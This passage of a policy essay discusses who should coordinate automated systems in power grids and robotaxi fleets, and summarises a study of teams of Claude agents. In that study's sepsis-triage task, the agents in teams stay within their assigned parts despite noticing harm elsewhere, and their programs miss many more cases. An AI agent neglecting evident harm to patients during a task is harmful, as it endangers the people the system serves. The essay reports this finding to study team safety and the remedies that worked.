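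Reid and colleagues' framework concerns agents built on language models, and they do not claim that it fits other kinds, but infrastructure shows the same pattern. Waymo's fleet is under singular governance, so the company could change how every car treats a blackout. A grid is closer to a federation. Data centres have been connected to the grid's wires but outside its reliability rules, and registration would bring them under those rules. A street shared by two robotaxi companies and human drivers is between a federation and an open environment. Traffic law provides common rules, but it does not govern how one company's software reacts to the other's.

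In the framework, the useful question about each failure is who is in a position to act. Waymo alone could shorten its queue for remote help. The city could put batteries in its traffic signals. Waymo and the emergency services had to act together to clear a path for an ambulance, under an arrangement they should have made beforehand. Reid and colleagues also identify risks that no existing organisation is responsible for. They describe these risks for policymakers but do not recommend how to address them.

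### Shared responsibility inside one team

A single organisation can also fail to look after the system as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) shows this with agents that worked for the same employer towards the same goals. In one task, they had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmer agents running the same model.

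With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

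Agents in teams often stayed within their assigned part even when they noticed harm elsewhere. That is reasonable for each agent, since programmers who rewrite each other's work cause other problems. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety did not solve the problem either.

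The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down safety requirements for the finished system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with the power to change anyone's files. In ten further tasks on writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team had a similar effect for Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

These were software and consulting tasks, and all the agents were Claude models. Neglect of shared responsibility explained the gap less clearly on the news task than on the sepsis task. Infrastructure is probably harder, because rival companies also have conflicting goals and would not let a competitor rewrite their software. Still, the result helps interpret the rules above. Collecting data, as NERC's alert recommends, lets someone detect a danger to the whole system. The safety lead could also remove the danger, but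 giving anyone that power over other companies' equipment is much more contentious.

### Central authority, shared protocols and markets

The case for a central authority is that it can consider the whole system and act on it, and everyone can tell whom to blame when it fails. Its main weakness is that a mistake or a broken connection at the centre affects everyone. It also needs a great deal of private information. NERC's list of data to collect from data centres includes commercially sensitive details such as their backup settings, how fast their demand can change, and whether they train AI models or mine cryptocurrency. For households, the equivalent is a record of when each family charges its car. Accountability can also suffer if companies stop checking their own equipment because the operator has approved it.

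Shared protocols avoid much of this. A charger that waits a random time before starting, or a data centre that stays connected through a short dip, helps the grid without sending anyone data, and it still works if communications fail. But a bad rule can spread to every device, as Germany's 50.2-hertz threshold did. If everyone complies and the system still fails, the blame falls on whoever wrote the rule, who seldom pays for the damage. Agreeing on rules is also slow. NERC set up its task force on large loads in 2024, and its first standards for them will apply in 2027 at the earliest. Regions may settle on different rules in the meantime. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), six American grid operators have filed separate plans for connecting large customers, and no national approach is emerging.

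Markets suit cases where owners know better than any authority how a change would affect them. New Jersey plans to pay households that let their thermostats, batteries and chargers reduce strain on the grid. Its regulator estimates that a 3% cut in peak demand could save about $60 million a year, according to T&D World's *New Jersey Joins Growing VPP Movement in PJM Region*. Participation is voluntary, which respects people's choices but means grid operators cannot count on households to take part. Markets also bring back the problems of synchronised demand and false baselines, and checking a household's baseline requires detailed data about its habits.

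Regulators have begun to settle who is responsible for automated trading. In November 2026, FERC's enforcement staff issued guidance stating that a company remains responsible for market manipulation even if its AI chose the trades (Baker Botts, *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance*, 2026). The guidance also recommends testing AI strategies on past data and auditing them regularly. The guidance is sound for one company's software, but less useful when several owners use the same bidding product and prices rise without any of them manipulating the market.

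The time available should largely decide which approach to use. The short circuits in Virginia in 2024 were too brief for an operator's instruction or a price to help, so only a rule already built into the equipment could have kept the data centres connected. Restoring balance after the July 2026 loss took minutes, and only a central authority could have coordinated that. Prices work over hours, when cars can wait to charge. Since each approach can undermine the others, the system operator should have a duty to check their combined effect, with access to the settings it needs and penalties for owners who misreport them.

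Cities could give a similar role to an emergency controller, who could hold fleets at their depots, close areas to them and require companies to share the positions of stopped cars, but only during a declared emergency. Restricting these powers to emergencies would limit the loss of privacy. Cars would still need their own rules for clearing a junction if the controller could not reach them. California's two-minute message already provides part of this power, but it works for only one company and one area at a time.
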